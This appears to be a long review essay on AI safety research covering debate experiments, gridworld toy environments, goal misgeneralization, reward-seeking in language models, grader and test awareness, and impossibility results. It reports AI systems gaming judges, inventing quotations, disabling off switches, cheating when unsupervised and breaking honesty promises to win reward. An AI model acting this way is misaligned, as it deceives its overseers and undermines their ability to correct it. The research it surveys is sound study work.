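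*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results of debate experiments. In its experiments, a proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. For comparison, the judge also hears the proposer defend the solution without a critic.

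The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, according to a review of the transcripts. The ranges cover a longer and a shorter version of each format.

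| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

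The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. In the first three pairings, debate mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The judges in the last two pairings tended to summarize the objection as if it were testimony, and they did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. The theorems assume something close to the second condition, that the judge always examines the disputed point, but two of the five judges often did not.

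The explanation is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so the data cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The first gain in the table also shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions.

Two further findings limit what we can conclude about the theorems from this experiment. In the successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, whereas the 2018 theorem depends mostly on the later rounds, which narrow the dispute. The judge's accuracy in those pairings also ended up within 3 points of the critic's. That is encouraging if the critic is honest, but the experiment didn't test a critic trained to win or required to dispute correct solutions.

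Some reported gains may not come from the arguments. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of AI judges debate each other and saw accuracy rise by up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge faced a strong one. But their software recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not count how often this happened. They therefore do not attribute the improvement to the debates.

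### Training a model by debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. One model played both debaters:

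1. Alice solves a problem and gives a final answer.
2. Bob reads her solution and criticizes it.
3. A weaker model, which never changes during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If she wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one copy of the model without Bob and another by rewarding correct answers directly.

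At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems, against 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true labels. The later results matter more for safety. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add commentary in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included it. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

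Debate is meant for tasks where developers lack the correct answers, so they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and would not know when to stop training.

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the paper's 99.87% probability that debate was better overstates the evidence for it. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes the figure too high. They also pooled four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three baseline runs. For debate, they cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning could itself delay exploitation of the judge, though it would not obviously produce a higher peak.

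A second experiment used a weaker version of the judge, which could not reason step by step and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice exploited this judge quickly. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped further, bringing her accuracy close to what ordinary debate achieved with the stronger judge. Extra rounds can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness, as the theorems suggest. The content of Alice's replies was less encouraging, because she filled them with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

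Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training she obeyed, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Later she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. In this setting, solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. This is a mild test, however, because training can override an instruction more easily than a goal the model has already learned.

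### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate protected the judge from Alice, but Bob also had a reason to mislead it. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

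AI judges often favor longer answers. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and found a bias of about 55% in the smallest judge they tested and about 13% in stronger ones. One of the stronger judges also changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. Asking the same model several times does little to correct such errors. For one family of judges on a deliberately difficult test, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94, so the votes were wrong in nearly the same cases.

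Even with the limit, Bob rarely conceded by the end of training. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to object anyway, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He bluffed against the weakened judge, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming she had misread the question.

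Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a more severe version in a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. Their critic learned to make spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with a solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's accuracy still rose. The two studies used different models, and Wells and colleagues used problems so easy that they had to limit how much their model could reason. Comparing the studies therefore does not show why the judge held up in only one of them.

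In both studies, the answers improved even though the critic sometimes cheated. A proposer who faces a hostile critic may still do best by being right, even if the judge often rejects right answers. Developers who only want good answers might accept the judge's errors, but those errors would be a serious problem if developers also relied on the verdicts, for example to decide whether a system was safe to release. The main debate theorems guarantee correct verdicts or correct answers, depending on the protocol. These experiments show that training can improve the answers while making the verdicts worse.

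Kenton and colleagues tested more directly whether Bob could win by telling the truth. They fixed Alice's solutions and rewarded Bob whenever he persuaded the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not it favored Alice. Bob improved only slowly. The same model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that alone, so the cause was not a lack of ability. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too stubborn. This is probably the hardest experimental result to reconcile with the theorems, which assume that a debater who knows where the error is can get the judge to see it.

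It is also unclear how much the critic's training contributes. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's result is weak evidence against training the critic, because its main experiments covered only 28 questions and selecting among existing samples cannot produce a strategy that a model discovers gradually over thousands of problems.

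### Judge quality and the gap in ability

Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If reward hacking depends on the gap in ability, a judge that is good enough today could fail with next year's model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questioned this account by training two small models on school mathematics with eight judges and no debate.

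In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The answers looked fluent and were often nearly right. The strongest judge accepted one in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were fooled less in the end. The size of the gap between judge and model predicted this less well. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the model with the larger gap in the judge's favour fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. However, 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the model, which is the case debate is meant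 for.

A judge's error rate on ordinary answers poorly predicts its error rate on the answers that training produces. By the end of Wang's runs, even the strongest judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, up from about a fifth. Developers who rely on a limit on the judge's errors, as in Irving's proposal, would therefore have to measure those errors on the answers that training produces.

Part of the reason may be that persuasion skills carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the model rewarded for winning the judge's approval lost less of its ability to do so. They suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

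### Equilibrium and the protocols in the theorems

The theorems describe debaters at or near an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy. The win rate can stay steady during training while both debaters improve at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues checked for an equilibrium by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. At first, later versions of each player did better against a fixed opponent. After about 40% of training, neither improved consistently, and the players did not appear to be cycling through strategies.

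This is good evidence that training had settled down, but it does not show that the players had reached an equilibrium. Each player faced only nearby versions of its opponent, so a strategy that training never tried might still have beaten it. The prover-estimator theorem also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob replies, whereas here the two shared one network and learned at the same time. The theorem can require scores within millionths of a point of the best possible, and differences that small cannot be detected from win rates in a sample of debates.

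None of these experiments used the protocols for which the strongest theorems hold. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge checks a single disputed step, but Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Even if it noticed a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to solve the whole problem, because a flawed solution can end in the right answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. Elasky and colleagues also distinguish their format from both doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate.

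Anthropic (2023) also had its judge evaluate an entire argument in a single transcript, without the branching structure of some versions of the original proposal. It expected this to make debates less brittle, but also to make some questions very laborious or even impossible to settle. The 2026 experiments also did not require arguments to be stable, so they did not test whether useful claims usually have stable arguments or whether debaters can find them. Arcadia Alignment says it is particularly interested in testing protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler claims.

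## What results from toy environments show about deployed systems

The debate experiments used questions with known answers to learn about questions whose answers are unknown. Much other research in AI safety relies on toy environments, which are artificial worlds simple enough for researchers to know exactly what an agent did and what it should have done. A toy environment may be a grid of a few dozen squares or a video game with one kind of prize. Like an idealized model, it leaves out most of what surrounds a real system, but its results come from running an agent rather than from a proof.

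Researchers use results from toy environments either as counterexamples to general claims or as reassurance about deployed systems. A single agent in a single game, however simple, can refute the claim that an agent trained with the right reward always learns the right goal. Success in a toy environment is a reason to expect success in a deployed system only if the two settings are alike in whatever made the method work, and an experiment in only one of them cannot establish that. A counterexample does not depend on this similarity, but it disproves only the general claim and does not show that any deployed system will fail.

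### Small worlds with a hidden score

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built nine worlds of at most 10 by 10 squares for reinforcement learning, in which training makes an agent's actions more likely if they lead to reward. The agent typically loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Each world also has a hidden score, which measures what the designers really wanted and which the agent never sees. In several worlds the agent can earn a high reward and a poor hidden score:

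- In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. It can earn as much by stepping back and forth as by completing laps.
- In the tomato garden, the reward depends on how many plants look watered. The agent can put a bucket over its head that makes them all look watered.
- In the absent supervisor world, a shortcut costs 30 points, but only in the half of all runs in which a supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points every time.

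Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to cheat in all three of these worlds and took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. In another world, the agents learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge. When the researchers moved the bridge by one square, some agents ran straight at the lava, and the two algorithms averaged −78.5 and −72.5, although a score of about 40 was possible.

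One theoretical prediction held up. Earlier work implied that an algorithm of Rainbow's type would have no reason to disable an off switch, while one of A2C's type might. A2C did learn to disable it, and Rainbow did not. But the result for Rainbow depended on a small change to the program. To meet the theorem's assumption, Rainbow had to learn from the action the agent actually took during an interruption, not the one it had proposed.

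Leike and colleagues proposed the worlds as minimal safety checks. They argued that an algorithm that behaves badly in such a simple world is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one, but warned that a set of tests "can only point out the presence of a problem, not prove its absence".

The argument for minimal checks goes further than a counterexample because it uses failure in a toy environment to predict failure elsewhere. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) give some evidence on this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They ran four language models in text versions of the same nine worlds, telling the models which moves were available but not what the goal was.

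The four language models avoided some of the failures from 2017. The earlier agents had stepped into the water more than a hundred times while learning to cross an island, and Rainbow in its usual form had learned to drink a flask of whisky that made it move mostly at random. All four language models nearly solved both worlds without training in them. The earlier failures were informative about the algorithms that failed but were a poor guide to systems built differently.

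Some of the new failures have more to do with the toy environment than with safety. GPT-5-mini sometimes walked into the lava because it misjudged its position in a grid of text characters. In the absent supervisor world, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The gap between GPT-5-mini's average reward (28.09) and its hidden score (13.39) therefore does not show that the models were exploiting the supervisor's absence, although it resembles the cheating seen in 2017. An agent that always takes the shortcut loses 30 points on the visible score in half of the runs and on the hidden score in all of them, which by itself produces a gap of 15.

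A good score can be just as misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.27 in the off-switch world, which suggests that it accepts interruption. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption square, marked with the letter I, for an object to collect. It walked onto the square, could not move any further, and concluded that it had picked the object up. There is no reason to expect the model to behave as safely if the square were marked with a different symbol.

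The finding that carried over best is that training can raise the visible reward without improving the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao saw this when they trained smaller language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward in some of these worlds, because the models settled on a strategy that earned reward before they had discovered the safe one. Very different agents had shown much the same pattern in 2017, so the two experiments together are better evidence of a general problem with flawed rewards than either would be alone.

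### Agents that ran past the coin

In the boat race, the designers' reward was wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed that an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The obstacles differed between levels, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

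Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the coin was then put in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability, because an agent that is still capable can do more damage.

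The same effect appeared in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting every key they could find when keys were plentiful. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line were made to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Neither choice was correct, because training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. The agents went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

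These results are conclusive as counterexamples. They show that the right reward does not guarantee the right goal, and no fact about larger systems could change that. The evidence about repairs is less general. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In the maze, the mouse kept relying on position until the cheese had varied over quite a large area. A developer who had tuned the repair on CoinRun could have misjudged how much variety even another simple game needed.

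The repairs also depended on knowing what would change. Langosco and colleagues could vary the coin's position because they had planned to move it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that learned the right goal without further rewards, but it still had to practise on levels where the coin had moved. Developers of a deployed system do not know which coincidences in their training data will later stop holding. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, look for more general rules by comparing over 100 sequences of training tasks in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features of the environment as one influence on what agents pursue.

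### Agents with no preference about shutdown

Elliott Thornley has proposed a way to make agents that do not resist shutdown. The off-switch game tries to give a robot a reason to want human correction, whereas Thornley's proposal tries to remove any preference between a longer and a shorter run. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in this way in gridworlds. They measure Usefulness, roughly how well an agent does its task, and Neutrality, which is

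−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half of the time scores 1. An agent that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The training method discounts the reward for repeating a length, so an agent does best by varying the length and still doing its task well. Cullen and colleagues' agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

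A success like this also refutes the claim that training an agent to be useful always makes it favour longer runs. It offers much weaker reassurance about deployed systems, because an agent can behave neutrally in the training worlds by learning something that only resembles neutrality there, just as "go right" resembled "get the coin".

Neutrality is also not quite what developers want. When a perfectly neutral agent can choose between two run lengths without giving anything up, it chooses the longer run half of the time. The proposal relies on the further claim that an agent with no preference about length will make no effort to resist shutdown. The measure would also be harder to apply to a language model that works on a computer for days. A run in a gridworld has an obvious length, but for the language model, developers would have to decide whether a run ends when the model pauses, hands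 its work to a copy, or starts again from its own notes.

### Language models that try to please the grader

The CoinRun problem has a close counterpart in language models. Developers commonly use an automated grader to score a model's answers during training. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the tendency to follow the grader *reward-seeking*. They found a way to separate the two explanations, much as moving the coin did:

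1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards one behaviour and some other authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
3. Train the other copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents have to mention both authorities, because when an early version described only one, models inferred what the other would want. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain programming style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

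Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gap between the two conditions is more reliable than the separate percentages, because reading so much about honesty seems to have made the early version more honest in both.

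The results were similar for harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

This is much closer to a deployed system than any gridworld, but there are still differences. The versions of o3 had not had the safety training that normally precedes a release, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. But models built for research can be unusually easy cases. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow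 subject leaves strong traces in its internal activity, which simple tools can read. A trait that a model picked up gradually in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

The result does not carry over to every language model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this sort of training. This was a course project on a single model, so it does little to undermine the measurements on o3, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained with automated graders becomes a reward-seeker.

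Models that have learned to cheat seem to shift more towards what a grader prefers. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on open cheating makes models misbehave on unrelated requests. Developers can partly remedy this by writing training instructions that allow the rewarded behaviour, but models trained this way can still generalize badly.

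More varied training helped the CoinRun agents because, once the coin moved, going right was no longer enough to earn the reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that variety alone will eliminate reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns full reward on each new task too. The failure seen in CoinRun also appeared in a frontier language model, but more varied training may not fix it there.

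### How traits spread in training

Variety might even make reward-seeking more common. To find out, researchers have begun to study how training changes the frequency of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation that George Price developed for the study of evolution. In the simplest case, with a fixed list of possible answers, it is

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, s).

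Here s is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, and w is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if w tends to be larger for answers with the trait.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones begin with a compliment. Compliments then appear in 50% of answers. If a training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8, the new share is

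0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Compliments have become more common, although the grader rewarded only correctness.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tests the equation on a table of this kind, in which each answer permanently has or lacks the trait. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became less common, as the equation predicts. In a language model, a training step that makes one answer more likely also affects the model's answers to other questions, so the next experiments test the equation on small language models, using traits in both their outputs and their internal activity. Even an accurate equation of this kind requires measurements of the covariance, which may differ in environments that developers have not tried.

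Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more ambitious framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It aims to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate this subject with quantities that researchers can compare and test. The framework predicts, for example, that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research reports that experiments on several training pipelines support the framework. This is encouraging, but the framework could describe those training runs correctly and still be wrong about much larger ones.

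*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, reaches a similar conclusion about variety. The intuition is that a trick that works in one environment out of a hundred gains from only a hundredth of the training, while reward-seeking gains from all of it. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. When the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking wins from those where it loses. If the slope were −1, for example, reward-seeking that started out ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety to win.

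This does not contradict CoinRun, where variety helped because going right worked in only some of the levels. Which toy is the better guide depends on whether the unwanted strategy keeps working as the tasks change. The intuition also assumes that reward-seeking is a single habit that every environment strengthens. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking can vary with context, so a model might think about graders while programming but not in ordinary conversation. If models learn it separately for each kind of task, variety would strengthen reward-seeking less than the toy model suggests.

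### Tests that a model can recognize

A safety test of a language model is meant to show how the model will behave in use. If the model can tell that it is being tested, the test is also a toy environment, because it differs from real use in a way that may affect the model's behaviour. Leike and colleagues built the absent supervisor world to illustrate this problem, and compared it to the diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Their agents received a direct signal of whether the supervisor was present, whereas a language model has to infer whether it is being tested from details of the task. More capable models are likely to be better at this.

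If most of a model's training tasks came with a grader, it may have learned, without any intent to deceive, to behave well when a task looks graded, much as the CoinRun agents learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Good test results would then be accurate for situations that look like tests but would not show how the model behaves in other situations.

Højmark and colleagues found cases in which models recognized that a question about graders and users was a test, and sided with the users because they expected the test to reward that. The researchers printed only selected examples, which don't show how common this behavior is. The behavior is one reason they trained false beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt.

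Reading a model's written reasoning only partly solves the problem. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they sometimes took such actions without mentioning the grader. Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of the grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned.

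Awareness of the grader may also weaken safety training. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such training carried over significantly worse to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. The model may have learned what graders reward in certain settings without changing what it would do elsewhere.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative, because the model misbehaved even where it might expect supervision and so had more reason to behave well. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The same number of tests without incidents would have justified lowering the estimate by a smaller amount, unless Anthropic could also show that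 the models behave the same way when they do not suspect a test.

Leike and colleagues suggested narrowing the gap by inspecting real use at random, so that an agent always has reason to behave as if someone were watching. This makes deployment more like the test. It can work only while the inspectors can recognize bad behaviour and still do something about it, because a model that behaves well only to satisfy its graders has no reason to continue once they lose that power.

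## Whether proofs of danger or impossibility carry over better

A guarantee proved for ideal agents can fail because real agents are less capable than the proof assumes. Negative results don't seem to have this problem, because if perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power cannot do something, people and AI systems presumably cannot do it either. Nayebi defends the study of ideal agents by arguing that if alignment is hard even for them, limited reasoning, noisy messages and deception can only make it harder.

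### A lower bound for perfect reasoners

Nayebi treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. There are N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective is a function f that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different probabilities for the states and different information about which state is the true one. They exchange messages and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in light of new evidence. They have reached agreement when, for every objective f and every pair of agents i and k,

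Pr(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects, given everything it has learned. Suppose ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. An AI system that expects a score of 0.80 then agrees with a person who expects 0.77, and their expectations must be within 0.05 of each other more than 99% of the time.

The model makes agreement as easy as possible in several respects. Computation costs nothing, every message arrives intact, nobody lies, and all the agents know what kind of information the others have. Nayebi proves that there are nevertheless objectives and starting beliefs for which any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

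M × N² × log(1/ε).

With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.001, this is about 100 million bits if we ignore the unknown constant factor. That is 12.5 megabytes, far less data than developers use to train a language model. The factor N² may be too high, because it counts communication between every pair of agents separately, while a single agent could collect everyone's information and pass it on.

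The bound makes agreement impractical when M, the number of objectives, is astronomically large, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for roughly every state of the world. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, so agreement would take at least that many bits. Nayebi concludes that developers should look for a small set of values that most people accept, such as the scores in Nayebi's corrigibility theorems, rather than try to encode all human values.

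Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, and calculates that two of them might need about 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps to agree on a single objective. This number is an upper limit on the steps that one particular method takes, so it does not rule out a faster method.

### When hardness carries over

An impossibility result for ideal agents applies to real ones if the real task includes the hard cases in the proof and real agents can do nothing that the ideal agents cannot. For example, Turing proved that no general method can identify every program that runs forever. Real debugging tools are themselves programs, so none of them can do this either.

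Nayebi's agents have more computing power than any real agent, but they can only exchange messages. Developers of a real AI system can also copy it, study its internal activity, change its parameters or restrict what it can do. If a company and its AI system disagree about how to spend money, the company can deny the system access to the company's bank account, which may be enough for safety even though they still disagree.

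It is also unclear whether human values resemble the hard cases. The theorem shows that agreeing on some sets of objectives takes many bits, but real objectives overlap. Someone who knows what a person thinks about theft can guess a lot about what that person thinks about fraud, so one conversation may settle many questions. Agreeing on values that overlap in this way could take far fewer bits than the bound suggests. The theorem is therefore a good argument against treating every value in every situation as a separate problem, but weak evidence that alignment is hard in general.

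### Limits on black-box access

Another of Nayebi's bounds shows more clearly how an impossibility result can depend on what the agents are allowed to do. It covers agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by an amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples before they start exchanging messages. Since ν can be exponentially small, Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible states and agents can examine only some of them.

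The proof gives the agents only black-box access. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit password. Someone testing random passwords would need around ten billion billion attempts to find it, but someone reading the program might find it in a few minutes.

Cryptographers once mistook a limit on black-box methods for a limit on all methods. They were studying zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a prover might show that a map has a route visiting every town exactly once and returning to the start, without revealing the route. To show that the conversation reveals nothing about the route, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that is not given the route but produces conversations indistinguishable from real ones. Since the verifier could run the simulator alone,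 it learns nothing about the route from the prover.

A simulator has to answer the verifier's questions without being given the route. Almost all early simulators did this by *rewinding*, which means going back and trying again whenever they could not answer. In *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier*, Barak (2008) compares this to editing a film. A basketball player who scores on 10% of shots will probably never score ten times in a row, but an editor can make it look as if the player did by cutting the misses.

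Rewinding requires only black-box access to the verifier. Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved that no black-box simulator can work for a protocol with a fixed number of rounds in which the verifier sends only random numbers, unless the problem is so easy that the verifier needs no proof. Cryptographers doubted that access to the verifier's code would help a simulator, because using the code seemed to require reverse-engineering an arbitrary program.

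In 2001 Barak found a way to use the code without understanding it. In simplified form, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover commits to a program.
2. The verifier sends a random string r.
3. The prover shows that either it knows a route or the program it committed to outputs r, without revealing which.

A real prover has to choose the program before it sees r. If r has 256 bits, the chance that the program outputs it is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a prover who does not know a route will almost certainly fail. But the simulator has the verifier's code, including its random choices. It commits to that code, which outputs r by definition, and can then complete the proof without knowing a route.

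Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem still holds, but only for black-box simulators. Barak, Lindell and Vadhan (2005) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge* that some limits remain even when the simulator can use the verifier's code. For example, under certain complexity assumptions, the hardest problems in NP have no two-round zero-knowledge proof in which an honest prover always succeeds. But Barak and colleagues also point out that many of the earlier limits, perhaps most, do not extend beyond black-box simulators.

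Developers have their AI systems' parameters, so a limit on what testing can reveal does not rule out methods that examine those parameters. Such methods may still fail, because a safety inspector has to work out what billions of parameters do, whereas Barak's simulator only has to supply the verifier's code. The black-box lower bound for debate is harder to avoid, because nobody has the code of a human judge.

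### Optimal agents that keep their options open

Other negative results predict what ideal agents will do rather than prove limits on what they can do. The best known are the power-seeking theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which apply to agents that always take the action with the highest long-run reward.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, someone switches it off (outcome A). If it goes right, it can choose between outcomes B, C and D. Each outcome lasts forever. A designer can assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes in 24 ways. A has the highest reward in 6 of them, so going right is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters.

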